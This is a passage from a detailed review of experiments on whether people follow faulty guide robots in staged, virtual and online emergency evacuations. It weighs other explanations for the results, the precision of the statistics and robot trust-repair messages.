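*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a faulty robot loses its influence in a calm setting, as it should if people obey faulty robots only when frightened. Forty people each visited a house, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robot received them. It worked properly for some visitors, but for others it carried out the wrong selection and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

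The robot then asked visitors to throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop using a password it gave them. People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but were about as willing to do what it asked. Their willingness varied significantly with whether they could undo the effects of a request, but not with the robot's faults. With only 40 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the faults.

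The visitors' explanations appear in a second paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015). Twenty-six of the 40 said, in effect, that they had simply followed instructions, which the researchers call "autopilot mode". Eight mentioned the experiment or said they would not normally act that way, and six expressed regret. Nobody faced a deadline or a fire, so this automatic compliance does not require an emergency.

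People's stated trust can also survive errors in a calm setting. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students took turns with a robot dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that would help them decipher a code. When the dog searched badly and ignored its partner, trust fell substantially. When it searched badly but followed its partner and celebrated the partner's finds, students trusted it about as much as a dog that searched well. The finding covers only the trust students reported, not whether they would have followed the dog.

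### Whether danger explains the staged fire

No published evacuation experiment appears to have varied danger alone. The online maze experiments come closest. In them, people went back to a bad robot less often when the incentive was survival than when it was money. Moussaïd and colleagues changed the deadline, the penalties and the surroundings together. The virtual reality experiments had two kinds of emergency but no calm condition.

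The Georgia Tech studies also fit the danger explanation poorly. Participants followed the robot in the staged fire even though they rated the emergency as unrealistic. Unlike people in the survival maze, they had no countdown and knew of a usable door. If time pressure and uncertainty were the main causes, the maze should have produced more deference than the building. The smoke in the hallway may have made the front door seem less safe, but that alone seems unlikely to outweigh the other differences.

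Of the three influences, uncertainty has the strongest evidence, because people deferred more when they were unsure in several unrelated tasks. Time pressure sometimes increases reliance on automated advice, but the size of the effect varies with the task. Felt danger might still matter, but it is difficult to frighten people enough to find out, and ethics boards limit how far researchers can go.

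An experiment could test the effect of danger directly without frightening participants more than the staged fires already have. A robot that had got lost on the way in could offer to lead each participant out through an unfamiliar door. Half would leave amid smoke and an alarm, and the rest would leave because the session had ended. Giving half of each group a floor plan would show how much uncertainty about the route contributed. If 95% followed the robot during the alarm and 80% followed it without one, researchers would need about 75 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That total is nearly six times the number who took part in the main Georgia Tech experiment.

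## Explanations other than overtrust

If danger does not explain why everyone followed the robot in the main staged fire, participants may have had reasons that involved little trust in it, or good reasons to trust it. Wagner measures trust in a robot by the percentage of people who follow it, and critics of the experiment dispute this measure. The Georgia Tech researchers suggested several other explanations, and readers added more in the comments on *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, an April 2016 post about the experiment by the security expert Bruce Schneier.

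Some of these explanations, such as participants following the robot because they thought the smoke was fake, would make the result irrelevant to real fires. Others would still apply in real fires, since a real guide robot would also carry an official label and have an institution behind it.

### Disbelief in the fire

The participants knew they were in an experiment, and Wagner and colleagues admit that this makes it hard to stage a convincing emergency. Several people in the staged fire explained away the risk as part of the study. One of Schneier's readers thought it too convenient that an emergency guide robot turned up just before an emergency, and said he would probably have followed it to complete the scenario. Another noticed that the researchers' short video showed no floor wardens or other evacuees.

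The setting may also have reassured participants. *Does the Safety Demand Characteristic Influence Human-Robot Interaction?* (Poston, Lucas et al., 2016) discusses evidence that laboratories can distort how safe people feel. Someone who assumes that a university would not let a robot lead them into a fire would see little risk in following it.

But disbelief in the fire removes a reason to refuse the robot's guidance without giving a reason to follow it. A participant who thought there was no fire could just as well have left by the front door. If the 13 people with the circuitous robot had each chosen an exit by tossing a coin, the chance of all 13 choosing the robot's exit would have been about 1 in 8,000. Disbelief could therefore explain their behavior only in combination with something else, such as a wish to complete the study.

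If disbelief in the emergency affected whether people followed, those who found it realistic should have been less willing to follow a robot that had failed. Wagner and colleagues report that participants followed whether or not they found it realistic. But everyone in the main experiment followed, so no questionnaire answer could have distinguished those who followed from those who didn't. The virtual reality experiment provides better evidence, because its participants knew the danger was simulated, and those whose robot shut down still fled or hid.

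### Demand characteristics

The staged fire contained many demand characteristics, or cues about what the experimenters wanted. An experimenter had asked participants to follow the robot and told them the study was partly about how well it guided people. When they opened the conference room door, the robot was giving directions again, and nobody had told them the study was over.

People will do unpleasant things for the sake of a study. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, an experimenter ordered participants to give another person painful shocks. When the researchers asked those who had not deliberately disobeyed why they had complied, a scientific reason, such as not wanting to bias the results, came up 31 times out of 70. Participants in an evacuation study would presumably also follow a robot to a back door for such a reason.

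One of Schneier's readers found a hint of this in the video of the tour, where a young man follows the robot in tight circles before there is any alarm. He is very unlikely to have thought this was the way to the conference room, and seems to have been doing what he thought the study required. The three participants who went to the front door and asked the experimenter what was happening also fit this explanation, though frightened people might have done the same.

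However, people also take risks for robots when they don't know they are in a study. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment by Booth and co-workers in which a robot waited outside a locked university dormitory and asked people to let it in. According to Wagner's slides, the students had recently received a security warning. Groups let the robot in about 70% of the time, and people on their own did so about 80% of the time when it was disguised as a food delivery robot. Of the 15 people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in.

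The dormitory experiment shows that people sometimes take risks to comply with a robot even without demand characteristics (cues about what the researchers want). But holding a door open takes a few seconds, so the experiment doesn't show that people would follow a robot through a burning building without an experimenter in the background. The virtual reality experiment weakened demand characteristics, but didn't remove them, by letting participants choose their own exit first, and more than half still followed the robot into danger. The robot had told participants that its software was separate from the program that decided what would happen, so pleasing the robot would not obviously have pleased the researchers.

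### Politeness

Participants might follow a robot they distrust because ignoring it feels rude. If so, people should follow more readily when the robot looks human and speaks to them, and less readily as the downside of being polite grows. The dormitory result fits this well, since refusing to open a door to someone who asks is awkward and opening it has no immediate downside. The virtual reality result also fits, since more people followed the humanlike robot.

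Politeness is a poor explanation for why people followed the robot in the staged fire. That robot stood in a corridor and pointed, and it is hard to see why anyone would have felt rude walking the other way. Politeness also seems too weak a motive to lead many people past an open exit towards gunfire. It may have influenced the questionnaire answers more than the choice of exit, because it is easy to be polite by telling researchers that you trusted their robot.

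### Borrowed authority

Participants may have been trusting the people who built the robot, those who allowed it into the building, and the experimenter who introduced it, rather than the robot itself. One of Schneier's readers suggested that the robot was a proxy for whoever had told participants to follow it. Another imagined an uncle who drinks and lies. He would never take this uncle's advice, but he would leave by the back door if the uncle shouted that there was a fire and told him to go that way, because the uncle doesn't want him dead. Similarly, a robot getting lost is no reason to doubt that its designers mean well.

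Good intentions alone would not help a robot find an exit, so participants must also have assumed that somebody had tested it. This is a fair assumption about most safety equipment, such as fire extinguishers, which people rely on without inspecting. If so, participants overestimated how carefully the university had checked the robot, and the remedy would be stricter approval of guide robots, with less emphasis on changing how people see them.

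If people follow a robot because it borrows authority from the people behind it, they should stop when those people withdraw their support. Researchers at Georgia Tech came close to testing this when an experimenter told five participants that the robot had broken down. At least four of them followed it afterwards. That counts against the explanation, unless they thought the experimenter had since had the robot repaired, which another reader considered a natural assumption. In a clearer test, the experimenter would say that nobody should rely on the robot.

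Research outside evacuation gives limited support to the idea that people obey robots because of the authority of the people behind them. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, a robot or human coach asked people who wanted to stop practising a task to keep going. Most people complied with a robot coach, but they complied more with a human coach than with any of the robots, whatever the robot's size or likeness to a person. Cadets, who are used to a chain of command, were no more obedient to a robot with delegated authority than civilians were. If people obeyed robots mainly because of that authority, the cadets might have been expected to obey more.

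The example of other people can also outweigh a robot's authority. Nayyar and Wagner describe a simulated emergency in which participants could follow a robot or join groups of people running to a different exit. Most joined the crowd. The participants at Georgia Tech were alone with the robot, so they had no one else to follow.

### Smoke at the entrance

One of Schneier's readers thought the smoke in the entrance hallway was enough to explain the result at Georgia Tech, because people learn all their lives not to walk into smoke and to take the clearest way out. Another, who had taken part in a smoke-filled evacuation exercise, thought people might have followed the robot because its lights were the only thing they could see.

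If this account is right, people should go back to the familiar door when there is an alarm but no smoke. Work at Penn State by Nayyar and colleagues suggests otherwise. They set off smoke alarms while 14 people, aged 20 to 65, were reading in an office, and their description of the procedure mentions no smoke. Both exits had standard signs, and the robot led towards the farther one, which participants did not know. Twelve of the 14 followed it. The range of ages is also weak evidence against another suggestion from 2016, reported in The Christian Science Monitor, that students simply trust technology more.

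Smoke is therefore not necessary for people to follow a robot to an unfamiliar exit. But the Penn State robot had guided its participants properly beforehand, so smoke might still explain why people stay with a robot that has failed, by making the alternative look worse. Even so, three people at Georgia Tech went to the front door despite the smoke.

### A robot labelled for emergencies

Another of Schneier's readers objected that the robot was labeled for emergency use, and taking people to a conference room is not an emergency. He thought poor performance at a secondary job was weak evidence of how the robot would do its main one, and that the researchers should have made both trips emergencies. Others replied that both jobs consist of guiding someone from one place to another. One of them pointed out that a label does not make a machine reliable, since a toaster called infallible can still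 burn toast.

A robot that cannot steer will be a bad guide in any situation, but a robot with the wrong room number may still have the right map of the exits. It might also have information the participant doesn't. One reader thought the robot could have sensed flames behind the marked door. Another compared it to an electronic road sign, which drivers obey over a painted one because someone has probably updated it more recently.

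If people judged the robot by its emergency role, its mistakes on the tour should have mattered little to them, and a mistake during the emergency should have mattered a lot. The Georgia Tech results fit this pattern. Almost everyone followed a robot that had failed earlier, but only two of six followed one that pointed into a dark, blocked room.

### How much a mistake should change someone's mind

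Whether those choices were reasonable depends on how strongly each mistake suggests that the robot lacks information about a safe way out. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody measured what participants believed.

If 1,800 of 2,000 robots with the same label have the location of a safe exit, a participant who meets one of the 2,000 at random should be 90% confident that it has the location. If 30% of the robots with the location would botch the tour, compared with 60% of those without it, then 540 robots with the location and 120 without it would do so. A participant whose robot has just botched the tour should therefore be 82% confident (540 out of 660) that it has the location, a drop of only eight percentage points.

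Next, the robot points at a dark room with furniture in the way. Suppose that 90% of the robots that don't know a safe exit would do this, and 5% of those that do, perhaps because of a faulty arm or a way through that she can't see. That leaves 108 of the 120 robots that don't know an exit and 27 of the 540 that do. Only 27 of these 135 robots, or 20%, know a safe exit.

| What the participant has seen | Chance of this if the robot knows a safe exit | Chance of this if it does not | Her belief that it knows |
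|---|---|---|---|
| The label only | – | – | 0.90 |
| A botched tour | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Then pointing at a dark, blocked room | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

With the illustrative losses used earlier, 5 for searching alone and 20 for bad guidance, an evacuee should follow the robot if she is more than 75% confident in it. Following can therefore be reasonable after the botched tour in the main 2016 experiment, but unreasonable in the condition where the robot points at a dark room. Seeing it do so would reduce her confidence to 33% even if the tour had left it at its original 90%.

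The first half of that conclusion depends heavily on the example's assumption that a robot that does not know the way is twice as likely to make the mistake. If it is more than three times as likely, her confidence falls from 90% to below 75%. For example, if 20% of the good robots and 80% of the bad ones would get the tour wrong, her confidence should drop to 69%, and she should go her own way. An experimenter's statement that the robot has broken down seems like stronger evidence than a detour, so the decision of nine out of ten people to follow a robot that had broken down or stopped is harder to defend.

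The example also leaves out the front door. A loss of 5 for leaving alone is plausible for someone who has to search a strange building, but these participants had just come in by a usable door. If walking back to it carried a loss of only 1, an evacuee should follow the robot only if she is more than 95% confident in it, so she should ignore the robot even before it makes any mistakes. The label can therefore make following the robot reasonable only if the smoke also makes the front door look dangerous.

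Suppose she first thinks there is a 5% chance that the way back to the front door is unsafe in a fire. If smoke would appear in that hallway 90% of the time when the route is unsafe and 20% of the time when it is safe, seeing smoke should raise her estimate to 19%. After the botched tour, she thinks there is an 18% chance that the robot does not know a safe exit. If either wrong choice would mean a loss of 20, her expected losses are nearly equal, at 3.8 for the front door and 3.6 for following the robot.

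A near tie makes either exit a defensible choice, but it also makes it odd that none of the thirteen people chose the front door. If they had all weighed the exits carefully, their estimates would have differed, and some of them should have chosen it. They may all have put the danger from the smoke much higher than 19%. Otherwise, many of them probably didn't weigh the exits at all, which fits their reports that they had looked mostly at the robot.

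### Replies in favour of overtrust

The updating argument depends on its starting confidence of 90%. No participant had seen the robot evacuate anyone, and the main evidence that it could do so was its own label. Someone who starts at 50% should be only 33% confident after the botched tour, and should refuse to follow the robot. A participant might therefore update sensibly on the robot's mistakes and still overtrust it, because she was too confident when she first read the label. The researchers raised a similar concern, writing that people accepted the robot's stated purpose too easily.

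The questionnaires give some direct support to the overtrust explanation. Most participants recognised that the robot had made a mistake on the tour, so they didn't follow it just because they had missed the error. According to Wagner and colleagues, 81% indicated that following the robot meant they trusted it. But the researchers think participants inferred this afterwards from their own behaviour. Someone who has just followed a robot out of a smoky building may conclude that she must have trusted it, whatever she was thinking at the time.

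However, people who follow a robot do not always report that they trusted it. In the online maze with a cash bonus, 20 people went back to a bad robot without reporting trust. The 81% is therefore some evidence of trust, though weaker than if participants had answered while the robot was still pointing.

The virtual reality evidence against these explanations is stronger. Participants were free to roam, which counts against demand characteristics, and the control with the robot powered down counts against disbelief. The updating argument doesn't justify following the robot either. If each of its two navigation errors counts as much against it as the botched tour in the example, confidence in the robot falls from 90% to 69% before the emergency starts. If leading someone past marked exits towards a fire counts as much against it as pointing at the dark room, confidence then falls to 11%.

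The two errors may share a cause, in which case the second should count for less. In the version of the experiment that Wagner and colleagues described in 2022, the robot also held a short question-and-answer session with each participant in the laboratory beforehand, so a participant could reasonably have started with a good opinion of its competence. But even if she began 99% confident in the robot and ignored the second error altogether, her confidence should have dropped to about 73% by the time it led her away from the exits that other people were escaping through during the shooting.

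Of the explanations in this section, only politeness and demand characteristics could still account for some of the people who followed the robot. Following for either reason would be unwise, but it would not be overtrust in the strict sense, because a person who follows out of politeness may judge the risk correctly and accept it. It seems unlikely that many people would accept that risk in front of a fire they were treating as real.

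### An experiment to separate the explanations

Schneier wanted to know how the robot's authority compares with that of other guides, such as a man in a hazmat suit or an obviously panicky student. Some of his readers asked for a test with a human guide who makes the same mistakes as the robot, and one bet that a flashing sign reading "THIS WAY" would get the same result. Records of real fires can't show whether people would follow a human guide as readily, because nobody has counted how many people follow a staff member who has just got lost.

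The main comparison should therefore be between a robot, a person and a plain lit sign, all labeled "Emergency Guide". Each would lead half of its participants straight to the meeting room and the other half on the same detour through the wrong room. A series of signs could create the detour with misleading arrows. After the alarm, each would direct people to the same unmarked back exit. Researchers would need about 60 people in each of the six groups, or 360 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a drop in following from 90% to 70% between two groups.

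Smaller additions could test the other explanations one at a time.

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief in the fire | Ask people how likely a real fire seemed, before telling them the truth | Those who believed in it follow a failed guide less often |
| Demand characteristics | Pay people and tell them the study is over before the alarm | Fewer people follow |
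| Politeness | Have the robot point at the exit while facing away from everyone | Fewer people follow |
| Borrowed authority | Say that the building's managers have not approved the robot | Fewer people follow |
| Smoke at the entrance | Sound the alarm without any smoke | More people leave by the front door after a bad tour |
| Emergency label | Make the first trip a fire drill, which the robot botches | Fewer people follow than after a bad tour |

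The fire drill would be especially useful because participants would see the robot fail at emergency guidance, the job it is labeled for. If they followed it a few minutes later, the explanation could not be that they had only seen it do a different task. Researchers should also ask some participants, as they open the door, how likely they think it is that the guide knows a safe exit. Researchers would have to exclude these participants from the count of who followed, since the question would make them think about whether to trust the guide. Their answers would replace the invented 90% and 82% with measured values.

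If a person or a sign that made the same mistakes kept as many followers as the robot, the 2016 result would show how people take directions in an emergency, rather than how they respond to robots in particular. People might still be overtrusting their guide, but fire wardens and signs would need as much attention as robots. If the robot kept clearly more followers than a person who got just as lost, that would be good evidence that people excuse failures in a robot that they would not excuse in a human. The human guide would need careful rehearsal to avoid looking embarrassed or apologising, as people who get lost tend to do, because the robot at Georgia Tech did neither.

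## How well staged and virtual emergencies predict real ones

No ethics board would let researchers put people in a real fire to test whether they follow a robot, so every guide robot experiment uses a substitute that lacks some part of a real emergency. Wagner thinks this limitation matters more for evacuation than for most robot research. The fight-or-flight response strongly influences evacuees' decisions, and it begins only when people believe they may be in danger. Researchers may therefore learn little about real fires from an unconvincing fake emergency, but a convincing one could make someone panic and get hurt.

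### What each method leaves out

The table compares the three methods described so far with a fourth, the unannounced drill. No one appears to have tested a guide robot in such a drill with a building's ordinary occupants.

| | Realism | Control | Sample | Measurement | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online simulation | A game on a screen | High over the robot, none over participants' surroundings | Hundreds, fairly varied | Routes, choices, answers | Little risk |
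| Immersive VR | Visible fire or gunfire, in a headset | High | Up to a few hundred, mostly students | Also gaze, pupils, grip | Distress and nausea |
| Staged smoke | Real building, robot and smoke | Moderate | Usually tens, mostly students | Exit chosen, answers | Deception, risk of panic |
| Unannounced drill | Real building, no hazard | Low | Whoever is there | Delays, routes, congestion | Frightens people without warning |

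The measurement column matters because, as Wagner reports, recordings of participants' movements often conflict with their own accounts of what they did. In one simulation, some people who left with a crowd had first moved towards the robot's exit. A count of who reached which exit would miss this change of mind.

### The same alarm in a real room and a virtual one

Running the same experiment in a real setting and a virtual one is the best way to find out what the virtual setting changes. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, used a laboratory room and a virtual copy of it. They told 150 participants that the study was about head movements during a visual task. Ten minutes into the task, a fire alarm went off.

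Some participants were alone, and others had a companion who worked for the researchers and either walked out or glanced at the alarm and carried on. In the virtual room, the companion was an animated figure. The researchers described it as a recording of the previous participant, to explain why it never reacted to anyone. The table shows how many people left.

| | Real room | Virtual room |
|---|---|---|
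| Alone | 17 of 25 (68%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Companion left | 23 of 25 (92%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Companion stayed | 3 of 25 (12%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |

A companion who left raised the share of people leaving by 24 percentage points in both the real and the virtual room. A companion who stayed lowered it by 56 points in the real room but only 12 in the virtual one. With 25 people in each group, a 12-point difference could easily arise by chance, so researchers working only in VR would probably have missed the effect of a companion who stays, which is one of the best-known effects in the field.

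Both effects had the same direction in VR as in the real room, but the rates differed, and no single correction would make them match. People on their own were about half as likely to leave the virtual room as the real one, while people with a passive companion were, if anything, more likely to leave the virtual one. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the share of people who would follow a robot into danger in a real building would be higher or lower than the 59% who did so in VR.

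About nine in ten participants in each room rated the alarm as realistic. But 68% of those in the virtual room thought it was part of the experiment, compared with 20% in the real room. People can evidently find an alarm realistic without believing they are in danger. Kinateder and Warren point out that nobody took off the headset and left the building, as anyone who thought the virtual alarm was a real one should have done.

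The headset was an early, low-resolution model, so current equipment might narrow the gap. The experiment also had no smoke, flames or robot, so its results may not apply to emergencies that involve them.

### A headset against a laptop

Zhang, Paes and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of fire evacuation decision-making in immersive vs. non-immersive virtual reality*, compared two kinds of simulation. In one, 86 people wore a headset and walked around a tracked 7 by 8 metre space. In the other, 60 people moved through the same virtual room on a laptop with a mouse and keyboard. Everyone entered by one door, supposedly for a meeting. They then heard an alarm and left by one of three exits. Each person did this four times, so the later alarms were very unlikely to have surprised them.

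Zhang and colleagues used eight scenarios, which differed in how far away the exits were, which exits had smoke and how many simulated people were using each one. Headset users' and laptop users' choices differed significantly in only one scenario. The researchers attribute that difference to smoke at the familiar door, but three other scenarios also had smoke there and showed no significant difference. Each scenario had only about 43 choices from headset users and 30 from laptop users, so the test could have missed sizeable differences.

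When the researchers pooled the choices, they found clear differences in how strongly each factor influenced people. The table converts their estimates into odds ratios. For example, 0.10 means that smoke at an exit cut the odds of someone choosing it to a tenth.

| Feature of the exit | Headset | Laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Each extra metre away | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Ten more people using it | 3.7 | 1.2 (not significant) |
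| Familiar from entering | 4.0 | 0.8 (not significant) |

Smoke and distance made both headset and laptop users less likely to choose an exit, though the effect was weaker on the laptop. Only headset users noticeably favored the familiar door or exits that other people were using.

The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. They ran the headset sessions in June 2019 and the laptop sessions in June 2021, after the pandemic had begun. They also had no real-room group for comparison, so the stronger effects in the headset group are not necessarily more accurate.

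These results may help explain why robots that made mistakes lost followers online but not in the staged fire. If people at a laptop pay less attention to where others are going, they may also pay less attention to a robot. But if they aren't drawn to a familiar door, they should be freer to follow the robot. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Routes and timing

People's route choices in virtual settings match those in physical ones fairly well. Kinateder and Warren describe a comparison by Kobes and colleagues, who evacuated people from a hotel, sometimes at night while they slept, and had others escape from a computer model of it. Most people in both versions went to the nearest emergency exit. *Comparing the route-choice behavior of pedestrians around obstacles in a virtual experiment* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports similar agreement outside emergencies. In both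 the field study and the simulation, more people took the closer route as the difference in distance grew.

People in virtual fires tend to leave the way they came, as they often do in real ones. *Immersive virtual worlds* (2019) compared a simulation that used only sight and sound with one that engaged more senses, and most participants in both tried to retrace their steps. One participant, who did not find the fire very realistic, tried to jump out of a window. The researchers concluded that this person was treating the simulation as a game.

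Simulations predict the strength of each influence less reliably. In the hotel comparison, exit signs affected people more in the real building, while smoke affected them more on the screen. A screen-based experiment might therefore understate how many evacuees would choose a marked exit over a robot's route.

The evidence on timing is thin. Kinateder and Warren found no reliable difference between the rooms in how long people took to set off or how fast they walked, but only 73 people evacuated. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Arias and co-authors in which people wearing headsets took about as long to set off as people in a physical experiment, while people in a room with images projected around them behaved differently.

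Neither result is much help in predicting delays in a real fire. Survivors of the World Trade Center attacks spent time gathering belongings and looking for colleagues, whereas laboratory volunteers have few belongings with them and no one to look for. Walking times from the robot experiments in VR would be even less useful, because participants sat in a chair and slid their feet instead of walking.

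### Robots that made no mistakes

People appear to follow physical robots more often than simulated ones, even when the robot has made no mistakes. In the online office evacuation by Robinette and colleagues, 71% of people followed an efficient robot. In the real building, all 13 people with an efficient robot followed it.

The Penn State experiments show a similar gap. In an online version that Wagner describes, 75% of people followed a faultless robot that led them all the way out, but only 27% followed when one robot directed them to the next. In the group's largest physical evacuation, apparently only about five of 106 people refused. Part of the conflict between online and staged results therefore seems to come from a general difference between the two settings that would exist even if people treated errors the same way in both.

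Wagner's online figures also show a modest effect of errors. The share of people who followed the robot out fell from 75% to 60% after it made a mistake on the way to the meeting room. The staged fire could easily have missed an effect of that size. If a bad tour had reduced the true rate from 100% to 85%, there would still have been about a one-in-eight chance that all 13 people followed. The staged fire ruled out only a drop as large as the one in the online office evacuation, so the two kinds of experiment have conflicting results on how much errors matter, but not necessarily on whether they matter.

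These comparisons are less controlled than the one by Kinateder and Warren, because the participants and procedures differed as well as the setting. Wagner says his group's attempts to confirm its simulations with physical experiments have had "mixed results". He also cites an evacuation experiment by Boukas and colleagues in which a physical robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees.

### How precise the 2016 results are

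Even if a staged fire perfectly copied a real one, a small group could not measure the rate of following precisely. If all 26 people in a group follow the robot, the exact 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, extends down to about 87%. The lower end is the rate at which all 26 would follow only 2.5% of the time, and 0.87^26 is roughly 0.025.

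| Group | Followed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main staged fire | 26 of 26 | 87% to 100% |
| The same, counting two who stayed in the room | 26 of 28 | 76% to 99% |
| Circuitous robot only | 13 of 13 | 75% to 100% |
| Robot that broke down or stopped | 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| Robot that pointed to the dark room | 2 of 6 | 4% to 78% |
| Largest Penn State evacuation | 101 of 106 | 89% to 98% |

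In the main experiment, only the 13 people guided by the circuitous robot had seen it guide badly, so their interval is the relevant one for overtrust. Up to a quarter of similar people might refuse to follow such a robot. Computerworld overstated the evidence by reporting that all 26 had seen the robot enter the wrong room. It also reported that all five people who saw the robot break down still followed it, but five out of five is compatible with a true rate of following as low as 48%.

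The dark-room condition had too few participants, only six, to support a useful estimate of how many evacuees would obey such a robot. If only one evacuee in ten would obey, a group of six would still include two or more who obeyed about 11% of the time. If seven in ten would obey, the group would include two or fewer about 7% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with both rates, which a safety engineer would treat as very different problems.

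The result also depends on how one counts the two people who, according to Gizmodo, stood with the robot until the researchers came to get them. Counting them as relying on the robot gives four out of six, with an interval from 22% to 96%. The condition does show that some people will squeeze past a couch into a dark room because a robot pointed there, since two participants did.

These intervals account only for chance variation in who took part, not for differences between students and other evacuees or between artificial smoke and a real fire.

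### Who takes part

Most participants were young. The average age in Kinateder and Warren's experiment was 21, and about two-thirds of Zhang and colleagues' headset group were between 18 and 25. Age may matter. Zhang and colleagues cite VR research by Song and Lovreglio in which age, nationality and education affected whether people tended to follow other evacuees. Twelve of 14 people followed the robot in the Penn State evacuation with participants aged 20 to 65, but the interval for that result (57% to 98%) is too wide to show whether older people are more sceptical than students.

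Some participants also drop out of VR studies because the experience upsets them. In a study by McClurg and Wagner, 172 university students and staff played the attacker in a simulated school shooting. Thirteen stopped because of physical discomfort and seven because of emotional discomfort, and the researchers discarded their data. Fewer people might drop out of an evacuation experiment, since they would not have the distress of playing a killer. But if the most frightened participants leave, the results will describe the calmer ones, which is a problem for research on how people behave under threat.

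### Deception and consent

A staged emergency works best when participants don't expect it, but then they can't agree beforehand to being frightened. The Georgia Tech volunteers learned of the emergency only when it began. Kinateder and Warren also hid the purpose of their study. They stopped participants at the door, which limited the risk of injury, and explained everything afterwards.

Participants normally have the right to withdraw from an experiment at any time, but this right is of little use to someone who thinks the building is on fire, because she doesn't know she can ask the researchers to stop the alarm. In VR she can take off the headset, and McClurg and Wagner paid people who quit. Holbrook and colleagues warned participants in advance, which is fairer to them but makes the emergency less of a surprise.

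The need for secrecy also limits the size of staged experiments. Wagner recommends finishing within a few days and nights if possible, before word gets around. Because people are tested one at a time, this schedule keeps samples small, which is one reason the intervals for staged fires are so wide.

### Choosing a method

After experiments with 770 people, the Georgia Tech researchers published lessons about method. Asking people whether they trust a robot is difficult because they understand the word "trust" differently. Their answers can also depend on how risky the situation seems and on the exact wording of the question. Wagner adds that seemingly trivial features of a robot's appearance, such as signs, can change the outcome of an experiment. Two laboratories that use slightly different robots may therefore get different results for reasons unrelated to trust.

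Wagner proposes testing many factors in simulations or VR, then testing the most promising ones in a few realistic experiments. This would save time and spare people unnecessary alarms. But researchers could also drop factors that have real effects, as they probably would have done with the passive companion in Kinateder and Warren's virtual room. They should therefore be more cautious about dropping a factor that had no effect in a simulation than about pursuing one that did.

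In 2022 Wagner and colleagues planned to check their VR system against physical experiments. A year later, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that participants in VR acted in ways that "validly mirror" earlier studies of people and robots under threat. But they do not appear to have published a comparison using the same robot and errors in a building and in its virtual copy, so for now the claim rests on a general resemblance between quite different experiments.

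Online simulations are best for comparing robots, such as testing whether one kind of error puts people off more than another. VR can show whether a robot leads people past safety towards a visible danger, and recording where they look may help explain why. Staged smoke can show that people who expect no emergency will follow a physical robot, and the larger Penn State study gives a reasonably precise rate of following for mostly faultless conditions. Unannounced drills could show how a building's usual occupants respond, including people too old or too busy to volunteer for a university study.

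None of these methods can measure what percentage of people would follow a faulty robot in a real fire. An engineer who needs that number for an evacuation model would do better to run the model with several values, from about 25% to 100%, than to rely on one experiment's result.

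## Apologies, promises and explanations after an error

Trust repair is an apology, promise, explanation or other act meant to restore trust after a violation. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette and colleagues tested whether a short message from a robot could do this. Their work included the online office evacuation in which only 24% of people followed a robot that had taken a roundabout route. The message did restore trust, but apparently only if the robot waited until the emergency to give it.

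### Eight versions of one evacuation

The researchers recruited 480 people through Mechanical Turk and paid them $2 each. Participants followed a small simulated robot through an office to a meeting room. In one group it took them straight there, and in the other seven it first led them through and around another room. On arrival, participants saw a question on screen about whether the robot had done a good job. They then read that a fire alarm was sounding and that they could take any route but had to get out quickly to survive. They had 30 seconds. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while an exit sign in plain view pointed to another exit about as far away.

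The robot's messages appeared in a speech bubble above it, either on arrival at the meeting room or during the emergency. The table gives their exact wording. The counts for the six speech-bubble groups can be deduced from the group sizes, the test results and the overall total of 170 people who followed the robot.

| Route to the room | Message | When | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | None | – | 40 of 56 (71%) |
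| Circuitous | None | – | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Circuitous | An empty speech bubble | Emergency | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| Circuitous | "I promise to be a better guide next time." | Arrival | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Circuitous | "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here." | Arrival | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Circuitous | "I promise to be a better guide this time." | Emergency | 26 of 33 (79%) |
| Circuitous | "I'm very sorry it took so long to get to the meeting room." | Emergency | 21 of 34 (62%) |
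| Circuitous | "This exit is closer." | Emergency | 30 of 41 (73%) |

All three messages given during the emergency raised the share of participants who followed the robot significantly above 24%, to roughly the level of the efficient robot, but neither of the two messages given on arrival did. The researchers had predicted that timing would make no difference, because only a one-question survey and a short paragraph about the alarm separated the two moments. They concluded that a robot should wait to address its mistake until someone next has to decide whether to trust it.

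### How firm the timing effect is

After an early apology, 41% of participants followed the robot, compared with 62% after a late one, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). For promises, the difference between 40% and 79% was significant. *When Should a Robot Apologize?* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) reports 40% and 79% for both apologies and promises, but these figures match only the promises. When apologies and promises are combined, 41% followed after an early message and 70% after a late one, a difference that chance would produce about once in 1,000 times. Timing therefore mattered in this sample, but there are too few data to show that it mattered less for apologies than for promises.

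The early messages may have had some effect too. The share of participants who followed the robot was about 16 percentage points higher with them than with no message, and a test with groups this small would fail to detect a difference of that size more often than not. But just as many participants followed the robot when it showed an empty speech bubble, so the words may have added nothing. The late promise and the claim about the closer exit led significantly more participants to follow the robot than the empty bubble did, but the late apology did not.

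A bigger worry is that the analysis seems to have excluded more people from some groups than from others. After removing 30 unusable submissions, the researchers dropped 29% of the remaining 450 people, who could not later pick the robot's message from a list, leaving 319. The two groups with no speech bubble had no message to identify and apparently lost nobody, so the losses fell on the other six. If all eight groups began at about the same size, these six lost around 39% of their members, and the early-promise group lost more than half.

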